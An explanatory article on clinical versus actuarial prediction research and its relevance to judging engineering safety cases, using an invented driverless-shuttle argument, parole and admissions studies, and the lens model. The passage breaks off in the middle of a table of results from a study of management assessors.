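# Clinical versus actuarial prediction research and the holistic assessment of safety arguments

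## Expert impressions, explicit rules and safety cases

Psychological research on clinical versus actuarial prediction compares two ways of turning a set of facts into a judgment. An expert can study the facts and form an overall impression, or someone can apply a fixed rule to them, such as a formula or a points table. The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In nearly all the studies he reviewed, and in most of the many that followed, the rules were at least as accurate as the experts. Most of the predictions were about people, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or how well a student would do at college.

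Safety engineering requires similar judgments. Before a signalling system or a nuclear plant goes into service, its developer often has to explain in writing why it is safe, and somebody has to decide whether the explanation is convincing. That person relies mostly on expertise and little on explicit scoring rules. The psychologists' finding therefore raises the question of whether a simple rule would judge these explanations better than an expert does.

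### What a safety case contains

A safety case is an argument, together with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers also call it an assurance case, a wider term that includes arguments about security and other properties. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), ties any such argument to "a defined application in a defined environment". A bus that is safe at walking pace on a closed campus may be dangerous in city traffic, so a safety case for the campus doesn't establish whether the bus is safe in the city.

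Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) report in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that standards and regulations require safety cases in the car industry, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas. They also report interest from makers of medical devices and commercial aircraft. They consider safety cases most useful for novel systems, where established methods of assurance work less well or are hard to apply. Assessors also have the least past experience to draw on when judging such systems.

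The developer's engineers usually write the safety case, and an assessor, such as an independent reviewer or a certification authority, decides whether it is good enough. This division of labour guards against authors' known tendency to favour arguments and evidence they already believe. Diemert and colleagues note that this bias has contributed to severe accidents. One remedy is to require authors and reviewers to write down and then answer defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning.

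A safety case contains a safety argument, the reasoning that links the evidence to the top claim that the system is acceptably safe. The argument branches down from this claim into subclaims, each offered as a reason to believe the claim above it. A subclaim may have subclaims of its own, and every branch should end in evidence, such as a test report or an analysis of how parts might fail.

An invented example makes this concrete. The developer of a driverless shuttle bus claims that the shuttle's emergency braking is acceptably safe on its route, and offers three subclaims in support:

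- The list of hazards is complete.
- The design mitigates each hazard on the list.
- The tests represent the real roads on which the shuttle will run.

The first subclaim might rest on the records of a hazard analysis, the second on design reviews and fault tests, and the third on a comparison of the test track with the route. Each covers a gap that the others leave. Mitigating every listed hazard does little good if the list omits a child running out from behind a parked van, and flawless test results on a dry, empty track are weak evidence of safety on a wet street.

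Engineers commonly draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Each claim, called a "goal", is a rectangle, so the shuttle's argument would have one rectangle at the top and three beneath. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram between the two levels, can explain how the lower claims support the upper one. "Solutions", drawn as circles, refer to items of evidence. Other symbols record the context of a claim, the justification for an approach, and assumptions, which the standard defines as statements the author deliberately left unsupported. Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context.

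Two details of the notation matter for scoring an argument. First, a GSN diagram is a directed acyclic graph and only loosely a tree. No claim may support itself, even indirectly, but one element may support several others. A single test report could support both the second and the third of the shuttle's subclaims, and a flaw in that report would then weaken both. Second, the same statement can be drawn as an assumption or as a subclaim. In the standard's own illustration of an argument from the elimination of hazards, the statement that all credible hazards have been identified is an assumption. The shuttle's developer has made the equivalent statement a subclaim, and so has to produce evidence for it. If the developer had drawn it as an assumption, in an oval marked "A" instead of a rectangle, the statement would have been just as doubtful, but the reviewers would have received no evidence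 for it.

In GSN, an author who draws three subclaims under a claim asserts that the truth of all three would be enough to establish the claim. SCSC adds that drawing the diagram does not make this assertion true, and leaves readers to decide how far to believe the top claim. But no assessor knows for certain that, for example, a hazard list is complete. Assessors have only some degree of confidence in each subclaim, and GSN has no rule for combining these into a degree of confidence in the claim above. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, accordingly presents the notation as a way to explain how evidence can be interpreted, a more modest aim than measuring its strength.

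Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, describe how much assurance arguments leave to the expert. The expert has to decide whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one, how to treat conflicting evidence, and how much several supports add up to, especially when they depend on one another. Herd and colleagues want to replace some of that judgment with a calculus. Psychologists were debating the same step, from several partial judgments to one overall verdict, long before Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams existed.

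### Collecting information and combining it

Psychologists distinguish two ways of combining information into an overall verdict. In holistic judgment, people combine it in their heads. Meehl called this the "clinical" method because his first examples were clinicians. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe it as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, so a committee that decides by discussion is judging holistically, just as a lone expert is. In mechanical combination, people apply a fixed, explicit rule, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. The rule may be crude. Grove and Meehl count a single test score with an arbitrary cut-off as mechanical, along with regression equations and computer programs.

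An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule whose weights or rates come from recorded past outcomes, just as an insurer's premiums come from records of deaths and accidents. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's account of an early study at the University of Minnesota, which compared predictions of the first-quarter grades of 162 students who entered in 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school class rank and aptitude test score into an equation that researchers had fitted to an earlier group of students whose grades they knew. Five counsellors made their own predictions using the same two numbers, several further test results, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. The clerk did about as well as the counsellors without needing any understanding of students.

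The study also illustrates the remaining terms. A cue is any piece of information that goes into a judgment, such as the class rank or the counsellor's impression from the interview. The criterion is the outcome or standard against which judgments count as right or wrong, in this case the grades that the students went on to earn. Outcome feedback is information, received after a judgment, about whether it was right. A counsellor would have received it by comparing the predictions with the grades at the end of the quarter. Grove and Meehl point out that a clinic could easily arrange this by having someone tally hits and misses while the staff make their usual decisions, until a few hundred cases have accumulated.

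Writers on the subject often use "mechanical", "statistical" and "actuarial" interchangeably, but the difference matters for safety cases. An actuarial rule for the shuttle would need records of earlier safety cases, including the assessors' ratings and which systems later proved safe. A mechanical rule doesn't need such records. In a parole study that the Illinois State Board of Parole published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 background factors experts regarded as favourable or unfavourable for each prisoner, without trying to work out the best weight for each factor. Someone could write a similar rule for safety arguments now, but showing that it worked would be harder.

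Meehl's most useful distinction here is between collecting information and combining it. Grove and Meehl point out that someone can favour rules for combining data without distrusting what an experienced person notices. A psychologist can reach an intuitive verdict from a page of precise test scores, and a formula can use an interviewer's hunches once the interviewer has recorded them on a scale. The terms "clinical" and "statistical" refer to how someone combines the data, not where the data came from, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) also insist in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*.

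An expert may therefore supply the ratings while a rule combines them. The online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) illustrates this with a hypothetical case from heart medicine. Ordinarily, a doctor looks at an electrocardiogram and says whether the patient needs treatment. Under the alternative, doctors still read the electrocardiogram, but they name the features they look for and judge whether each is present, and a statistical model turns those judgments into a prediction.

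Some mechanical prediction procedures have relied heavily on expert judgment. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items. Grove and Meehl report that some were highly interpretive, such as a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient's character was "anal" or "oral". The scale's author also set the weights by judgment. The procedure was still mechanical because the total was fixed once the psychiatrists had filled in the items.

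In two studies, statistical combinations of experts' ratings of separate factors predicted outcomes better than the experts' overall judgments did. In the first, described in Meehl's book, skilled readers of social-work case files rated several fairly complex factors from each client's first interview, and a crude formula combined the ratings to predict "movement", the caseworkers' term for a client's progress. The formula's predictions correlated 0.62 with actual movement in the cases used to build it and 0.52 in 47 new cases. The same readers' overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. This was one small study, but a later one shows the same pattern. Dawes and colleagues describe pathologists who rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine dimensions and then rated overall severity. The overall rating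 bore little relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the nine ratings had a modest but significant relation to survival.

Dawes and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two activities is not always sharp. Someone has already interpreted almost every input to a formula. If a clinician reports an overall quality of the patient, such as "seems fragile", that may be one more cue for the formula, or it may be a holistic judgment under another name. Grove and Meehl add that psychologists have not adequately studied how finely to break up the information before applying the rule. The difficulty is worse in safety assessment, where even a single subclaim can summarise months of engineering work.

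### The assessor's three ratings

Suppose an assessor has read the shuttle's whole safety case and, before giving a verdict, has rated their confidence in each subclaim from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Both the shuttle and the ratings are invented.

| Subclaim | Assessor's confidence |
|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | 0.90 |
| Each listed hazard is mitigated | 0.95 |
| The tests represent real roads | 0.60 |

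Psychologists would call the three ratings cues, and the assessor has finished collecting them. Each rating is itself a small holistic judgment. To arrive at 0.60, the assessor weighed the weather on the test days, the mix of other traffic and whatever else seemed relevant, without using a formula. The assessor must now combine the three ratings into a verdict on the top claim.

The assessor can do this by impression, and might reason that two of the subclaims are strong, the third is a worry, the developer seems competent and the shuttle is slow. Or the assessor can apply a rule to the ratings, such as rejecting any case with a rating below a floor that the regulator set in advance. When judging by impression, the assessor can consider everything in the file, including things that none of the ratings captures. The rule uses only the three ratings, but it gives the same verdict whenever the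 ratings are the same.

An assessor who uses both an overall impression and a rule must still choose between them when they disagree. Grove and Meehl give the example of a dental-school applicant who an equation predicts will do well and a dean's committee predicts will do poorly. The school must either admit or reject the applicant, so it has to decide which prediction to follow. The shuttle either carries passengers or stays in the depot, so its regulator must likewise decide whether the verdict should come from the assessor's overall impression or from a rule applied to the three ratings.

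## What the comparisons of experts and rules found

One way to choose between an expert's impression and a rule is to use each to predict the outcomes of the same cases, then count the correct predictions. The earliest such comparison Grove and Meehl know of is Burgess's 1928 parole study.

### Burgess's parole table

Burgess's tally gave a prisoner one point for each of 21 factors in his favour, such as his age, type of offence and whether he had held a job before. It is a unit-weight rule, because every factor counts equally. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Schuessler notes in a paper on parole prediction that critics soon objected to the equal weights, arguing that some factors separate violators from other parolees better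 than others do.

Prison psychiatrists had also judged whether men were likely to succeed on parole, likely to fail, or doubtful. Meehl's book, which Pollock quotes, reports how often each kind of prediction came true:

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's rule | 76% | 69% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

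The rule was much better at identifying the men who would fail. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success, but they could classify hard cases as doubtful, while the rule had to make a prediction for every man. Meehl therefore thought it safe to favour the rule.

A body that grants approvals would care most about the middle column, which shows the share of approvals that went wrong. Of the men the first psychiatrist cleared, 15% later failed, compared with 24% of those the rule cleared. But a parole board could have made the rule as strict as it liked by requiring more points. With a cut-off of 16 points, the failure rate would have been about 1.5%, although very few men would have been paroled.

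Later accounts disagree about the details. Meehl's book gives 1,000 cases and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl correct the number of cases to 3,000, with 1,000 from each of three prisons, and mention three psychiatrists. Recht, using a cut-off of ten points, reports that the rule was 86% accurate on success and 51% accurate on failure, which would make it at least as accurate as each psychiatrist on both. None of these accounts shows the psychiatrists outperforming the rule overall.

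It is also unclear how much of an advantage the rule had. Meehl calls its results "postdiction", because Burgess scored the rule on men whose outcomes he already knew. Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters, since the sample was large, the list of factors was fixed beforehand and expert opinion decided which way each factor counted. But Burgess describes the method differently in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), an address to the American Prison Association. He explains that researchers first study many cases to find out which factors go with parole violation, and then total those factors for each man. If he worked that way in 1928, he used the same records to build the rule and to test it. With 21 simple factors and at least a thousand men, the resulting advantage was probably small.

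In 1933, Illinois began using statistical tables to predict parole violations. By 1936, its parole board received a statistical statement on every man it considered, and three prisons had their own tables. The table at Menard drew on 2,772 cases and sorted men into 18 groups, with violation rates from 1% to 99%.

### The studies Meehl reviewed in 1954

By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly he decided which to include. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. Grove and Meehl report that the test statistics in the exception, a study by Hovey and Stauffacher, were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

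The margins varied widely. In the Minnesota study of first-quarter grades, predictions from the clerk's equation correlated 0.45 with the men's grades, compared with 0.35 for the counsellors' predictions. For the women, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl saw no significant difference in this study in 1954, though he and Grove later called the difference for the men significant.

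The gap was far wider in the study of electroshock therapy. The 30-item scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatrists did so for 52% and 49%. Weighting all five grades of outcome by their number of patients gives an overall accuracy of roughly 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' figures may be inflated, because staff rated the outcomes at a meeting, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the psychiatrists' earlier forecasts influenced those ratings.

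At Harvard in 1936, by contrast, the experts predicted about as well as a formula. Three members of the freshman dean's office predicted the grades of 100 new students from school rank, entrance examination scores, letters of recommendation, a list of activities and each student's statement of why he wanted to come. The formula used only the school rank and the examination scores. All four sets of predictions correlated with the grades at between 0.60 and 0.70, and the formula had the second-highest correlation.

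A study by Melton is more informative about individual experts. Fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 new college students for 45 minutes to an hour each and predicted their first-year grades immediately afterwards. A two-variable equation derived from an earlier group of students had a smaller average error than the counsellors. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and three were more accurate, but none significantly so. Counsellors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own also tended to be less accurate than the equation, but this result was only borderline significant. Seeing the prediction did help the weakest counsellors, who caught up with the best.

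Meehl drew a cautious conclusion. In Pollock's extracts, he lists the defects of the studies and calls for further research to establish where each method does better. He noted that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. Soon afterwards, in a presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association, he argued that clinicians have powers that are almost impossible to duplicate, because they are the same kind of organism as their clients, but that plain prediction was a poor way to show them.

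### Three meta-analyses

Meehl's book prompted many new comparisons. Psychologists eventually pooled them in meta-analyses, which put the results of different studies on a common scale. William Grove led the broadest meta-analysis, published in full in 2000. It included studies in English since the 1920s that predicted health-related phenomena or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical prediction. The search found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons.

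Grove and Meehl counted a comparison as fair only if the expert and the rule made predictions about the same individuals, so they excluded comparisons in which only the expert could decline the hard cases. The expert also had to have at least the same information as the rule. In most of the studies the experts had more information, and the rule never did. Grove and Meehl accept this advantage for the experts because it could not explain a result in favour of the rule.

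To score a study, the researchers converted its accuracy figures to a common scale and took the median difference between expert and rule. They counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a win, which is equivalent to the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. The conversion enlarges differences between very high or very low hit rates, so a rise from 90% to about 95% would also count. Recht gives the threshold as roughly five percentage points, which is correct only at those extremes.

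By this standard the rules won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were ties. According to a summary by Palo Alto University, the rules were about 10% more accurate on average and much better in about a third of the comparisons. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should also count for the rule, since it usually costs less. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a supervised clerk with a formula. The saving would be smaller for a safety case, because an assessor must still read the whole file to produce the ratings that a rule combines.

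Ægisdóttir and colleagues published the second meta-analysis in 2006, for counselling psychologists who wanted to know when each method is better. They compared experts only with statistical formulas, not with other mechanical procedures. In their most stringent sample, of 48 comparisons, the formulas raised accuracy by 13%. According to Recht, the formulas did better in 52% of these comparisons, the clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were level in 38%. The experts did a little better than in Grove's collection, but the formulas still won about five times as often as the experts.

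*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) examined selection by employers and universities, with promotion, supervisors' ratings, training performance and students' grades as the outcomes. On average, predictions had lower validity, meaning they correlated less strongly with what people went on to achieve, when someone combined the information holistically. The loss was consistent across outcomes and appeared even when the information was combined by experts who knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, Decision Science News reported that switching to mechanical combination improved prediction by more than 50%. This is a large improvement in the correlation. A rise from 0.30 to 0.45, for instance, would be a 50% improvement, but it would not mean that an employer made 50% more good appointments.

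A more recent meta-analysis, for which the researchers registered their plan in advance, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of whether people would commit violent, sexual or other offences. It also found that formal risk assessment tools predicted better than unstructured judgment, even after the researchers adjusted for possible bias in the studies. This result does not extend to structured professional judgment, in which an assessor works through a set list of risk factors before making a personal judgment.

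### What changed the size of the gap

Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between experts and formulas varied with the kind of prediction, the setting the data came from, the type of formula and the amount of information available to each side. The Minnesota and Melton counsellors had interviews and additional test scores, but predicted no better than two-variable equations. Such studies show that people can have more seemingly relevant information than a formula and gain no measurable accuracy from it, though they don't prove that interviews are useless.

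In Grove and Meehl's results, experience made little or no difference once they allowed for how predictable the outcome was in each study, and years of professional education made none. The judges ranged from complete novices to highly qualified medical specialists, so a lack of variety among them does not explain the finding. This is uncomfortable for safety assessment, because seniority is one of the usual reasons for trusting an assessor's overall impression.

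The type of rule mattered more. Formulas with weights fitted to outcomes did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well, though Grove and Meehl add that the advantage of fitted weights can be small. Fitting weights for a rule about safety arguments would require a record of outcomes. Without one, the rule's advantage over experts might be somewhat smaller than the average in the meta-analyses. More elaborate rules, in which one cue changes the effect of another, gained only about two percentage points after Grove and Meehl excluded one very large study of a personality test.

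The eight studies that the experts won disappointed the researchers, who had hoped to identify fields where people do better than formulas. The studies came from different fields and professions and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute the eight results to a combination of chance and the experts' extra information. They acknowledge that someone who favours informal judgment could see the eight as rare settings where experts are better, but no one has shown this by replicating the results. If the two methods were equally good, the 72 studies with a clear winner should have split about evenly, but they split 64 to 8 in favour of the formulas.

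The experts' extra information is a flaw in the studies' design, but it also matters to a regulator, because the shuttle's assessor would likewise have more information than a rule that used only the three ratings. Even with that information, the experts in the studies seldom clearly outperformed the rules.

### Objections to the comparisons

Meehl himself raised the objection that the experts may have been unskilled. In the passage that Pollock reproduces, he complained that he knew too little about their skill, citing an "otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician". Only five of his studies reported results for each clinician separately. He doubted that using the best clinician in each study would change the score much, and he pointed out that the best of several mediocre guessers may have been lucky. One would have to follow the same clinicians over time to tell skill from luck.

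Four decades later, Grove and Meehl were blunter about practitioners who said the results did not apply to them. They imagined 20 studies with five clinicians in each, in which only one or two of the hundred clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who claims to be one of those few needs a track record to show it. Clinicians can build one because their patients recover or relapse. Safety assessors would find this harder because many of them rarely learn whether a verdict was right.

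Another objection is that researchers sometimes tested a formula on the same cases they had used to derive it. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because some of the fitted weights reflect chance features of those cases. Meehl conceded that this was true of several of his studies. He countered that only seven of the studies with several variables had fitted their weights by an efficient method, while eight had assigned them by judgment or in some other crude way. The objection does not apply to the Minnesota and Melton equations, which were derived from earlier groups of students.

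A practitioner might also accept that a formula worked elsewhere but doubt that it will work in their own clinic. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula has beaten clinicians by 20% in several places, it could lose half of that advantage in a new clinic and still come out ahead, unless the local patients are very unusual or the local clinicians very good. They add that clinicians also carry habits from the places where they trained, and seldom check whether those habits suit the new patients. This reply relies on formulas that have already succeeded somewhere, so it would not help someone introducing the first rule of its kind.

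Some critics have rejected applying group statistics to individuals. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he is certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. Developers of novel systems could say something similar about their designs. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be as useless as the statistics. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and another with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though he will play only once. They concede that choosing which group to count is a real difficulty,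 because an individual belongs to many groups with different rates. For a driverless shuttle, the group might be all buses, all driverless vehicles or all slow vehicles on fixed routes, and each would give a different figure.

Grove and Meehl also answer clinicians who say they want to change what will happen, not just predict it. They reply that choosing a treatment already involves predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely. An assessor who sends a safety case back for more tests makes the same sort of prediction.

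Recht accepts the evidence but calls the contest "a rigged game". The comparisons cover questions with a short list of possible answers, use data that someone has put into a standard form, and score both sides by their average success. He argues that a rule based on past rates is bound to do well under these conditions, and notes that Meehl himself thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht is right that this limits what the studies can show, and the criticism applies with some force to safety assessment, where an assessor may have to notice a hazard that nobody has listed. His argument explains the results themselves less well. Burgess's points and the judgmental weights of the electroshock scale were far from the best possible rules, and the people they were compared with often had more information, which Recht's argument does not account for.

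### How close the tasks came to judging an argument

The studies in the Grove meta-analysis covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, the choice and results of treatment, descriptions of personality, success in training and work, adjustment to prison or the army, parole violation, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. This range is much wider than the one Meehl had in 1954. But the search was limited to health and human behaviour, so studies of engineering judgment would not have qualified.

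None of these tasks required deciding whether a body of evidence supports a conclusion. A parole board predicts how a parolee will behave, and it can check its predictions a few years later by counting violations. The shuttle's assessor judges whether the subclaims are enough to establish the top claim. This involves predicting something about the system, but also judging the reasoning, which can be bad even if the system is safe.

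The Harvard study probably comes closest to testing how people assess a safety argument. Letters of recommendation and a statement of reasons for applying are meant to persuade, as a safety case is, and the dean's staff had to decide how far to believe them. The staff predicted students' later grades about as well as the formula, which ignored these documents. But the researchers didn't test whether the staff had correctly judged how well the letters supported the application.

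## Why simple rules do so well

Burgess's table gave a prisoner's age the same weight as his offence, yet it predicted about as well as the prison psychiatrists. Psychologists explain such results by splitting a judge's accuracy into parts and working out which part a rule improves. Many use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. In this model, the judgment and the outcome both depend on the same cues. For example, a counsellor's prediction of a student's grades and the grades themselves both depend on the student's test scores. The more closely these two relationships match, the more accurate the counsellor is.

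### The lens model equation

To use the model, a researcher needs a set of cases with the cues, the judge's predictions and the outcomes on record. The researcher then fits two formulas, each a weighted sum of the cues. One comes as close as possible to the judge's predictions, and the other comes as close as possible to the outcomes. An equation that Tucker published in 1964 links the judge's accuracy to these formulas and to whatever they leave unexplained:

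r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the five terms, all of which are correlations:

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- G is the match between the judge's weights and the right ones, measured by correlating the results of the two formulas.
- R_e is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
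- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the formula that imitates them.
- C is valid knowledge outside the linear model, the correlation between the parts of the judgments and of the outcomes that the formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the judge makes good use of a fact that is not among the cues.

Suppose a counsellor has a G of 0.9, an R_s of 0.75 and a C of 0, and that R_e for the students' grades is 0.7. The counsellor's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47. Applying the same weights consistently to every student would raise R_s to 1 and accuracy to 0.63, even if the counsellor learned nothing new about students. Perfecting the weights but applying them as inconsistently as before would raise G to 1 and accuracy to only 0.525.

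Even a perfectly consistent counsellor with perfect weights could not get above 0.7 in this example, because the cues do not predict grades any better than that. People often blame the rule for this limit. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, quotes a dean who wrote "Twice nothing is nothing" about a formula whose predictions correlated 0.4 with later ratings of graduate students, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's. Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in the ratings and the committee for 4%, and asked why anyone believed that the other 84% was predictable.

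The counsellor could also make up for inconsistency with knowledge that the formulas miss. In the invented case, C, which measures that knowledge, would have to be about 0.33 for the counsellor to predict as well as a formula that applied the same weights consistently. Karelaia and Hogarth looked for such knowledge in 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.) C averaged only 0.05. Accuracy averaged 0.55, match 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. With perfect consistency and no extra knowledge, accuracy would have averaged 0.64.

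Most of these tasks were laboratory experiments, often with only two or three cues, and the averages for experts are less favourable to rules. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.17 in tasks with expert judges, compared with 0.03 for novices. The experts' weights matched the right ones less closely than the novices' did (0.68 against 0.83), but this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the kinds of task the experts faced. Putting the experts' averages into the equation gives an accuracy of about 0.48. Making the experts perfectly consistent but removing their extra knowledge gives about 0.50. This calculation is rough, because averages of separate terms need not combine exactly, but it suggests that experts lose slightly more through inconsistency than they gain from knowledge the formulas miss.

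### Models of the judge

An easy way to make judgments perfectly consistent is to replace the judge with a formula that imitates the judge, called a judge model. Psychologists call this procedure bootstrapping, a word that statisticians use for something unrelated. A researcher collects an expert's judgments on perhaps a hundred cases, fits a weighted sum of the cues to those judgments, and uses that sum for later cases. In the lens model equation, the judge model's accuracy is G times R_e. The idea predates the equation, and Dawes traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who suggested using linear models to find out what was on a corn judge's mind.

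In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) built models to imitate the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic from the patient's scores on the 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. According to Dawes, 26 of the 29 models predicted the patients' later diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. Goldberg found that the models were still generally better when he built them on a small set of cases and compared them with the psychologists on new ones. But the gain was small. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' predictions 0.31.

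The improvement was larger for 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois, who predicted the first-year grades of 90 fellow students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. The model of each student's judgments predicted grades better than the student did. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades, compared with 0.33 for the students' own predictions.

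Dawes knew of only one published exception, a bankruptcy study by Libby in which most judges did better than models of their own judgments. Forty-three bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, against 72% for their models, and 77% of the officers did better than their own models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which can let a few extreme firms distort a formula. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers. An even simpler rule, which used only the ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly and was more accurate than 31 of the 43 officers.

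Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled these early studies with later evidence. They left out experiments in which judges received feedback, because people who make such judgments at work rarely get any. Across 52 tasks, replacing judges with models of their judgments raised the correlation with the outcome by an average of 0.07. They count the models as ahead in 42 tasks, but the rounded differences they list are positive in 35, zero in six and negative in eleven. The largest losses came from a study in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQs from Rorschach ink-blot test scores, where the models' correlations were 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the judges'.

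The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the experts' figure is statistically compatible with no gain. It is also close to the rough estimate of 0.02 calculated from Karelaia and Hogarth's averages. After correcting a smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar flaws, Kaufmann and Wittmann put the overall gain at 0.23. That figure describes judgments and outcomes free of those flaws, so someone who used a judge model in practice should expect a gain closer to the uncorrected one.

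In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, models of judges helped most when the outcome was predictable and the judge was inconsistent or inexperienced. They helped less when judges had to work out the cue values themselves instead of receiving them from the experimenter. Safety assessors are usually experienced and have to work out every rating from the file, which suggests that a model of the assessor would bring a modest improvement at best.

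### Equal and random weights

Judge models might succeed because they preserve an expert's sense of what matters and remove the noise. If so, an expert's weights should do better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Corrigan tested this in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974). For each of five tasks they put the cues on a common scale and decided beforehand in which direction each one pointed. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times per task. They also tried equal weights. Dawes gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes:

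| Task | Judges | Judge models | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

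Random weights did about as well as the judge models overall, and equal weights did better than the judge models in all five tasks. The best weighted sum for the Illinois grades had a correlation of 0.69. Dividing the other correlations by 0.69 shows how closely each method matched the best weights. The result was 0.87 for equal weights and 0.72 for the average judge model. The students would have come closer to the best weights by treating all ten measures as equally important than by following their own views about which mattered more. Dawes therefore thinks judge models succeed mainly because they are linear models whose weights have the right signs.

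The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is one of the weaker figures. It rests on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years.

Equal weights also did better than fitted weights in three of the four tasks where Dawes and Corrigan could test fitted weights on new cases. Chance distorts weights fitted to a small sample, and Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal ones. These findings are compatible with Grove's meta-analysis, where fitted formulas did better than sums, because those sums used raw scores that had not been put on a common scale and some of the fitted formulas came from large samples.

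*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) repeated the test with professional assessors. Psychologists with doctorates had used interviews, exercises and tests to assess 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The shuttle's assessor follows the same steps, with three subclaims instead of seven qualities. The paper compared how well the overall ratings and several mechanical combinations of the seven ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

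They used random weights in two ways. In one simulation they drew a set of seven positive weights and applied it to every candidate. In the other they drew a new set for each candidate, which imitates an assessor with no stable policy. They ran each simulation 10,000 times. The average correlations with job performance were as follows:

| Sample | Assessors | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
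|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Company B, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
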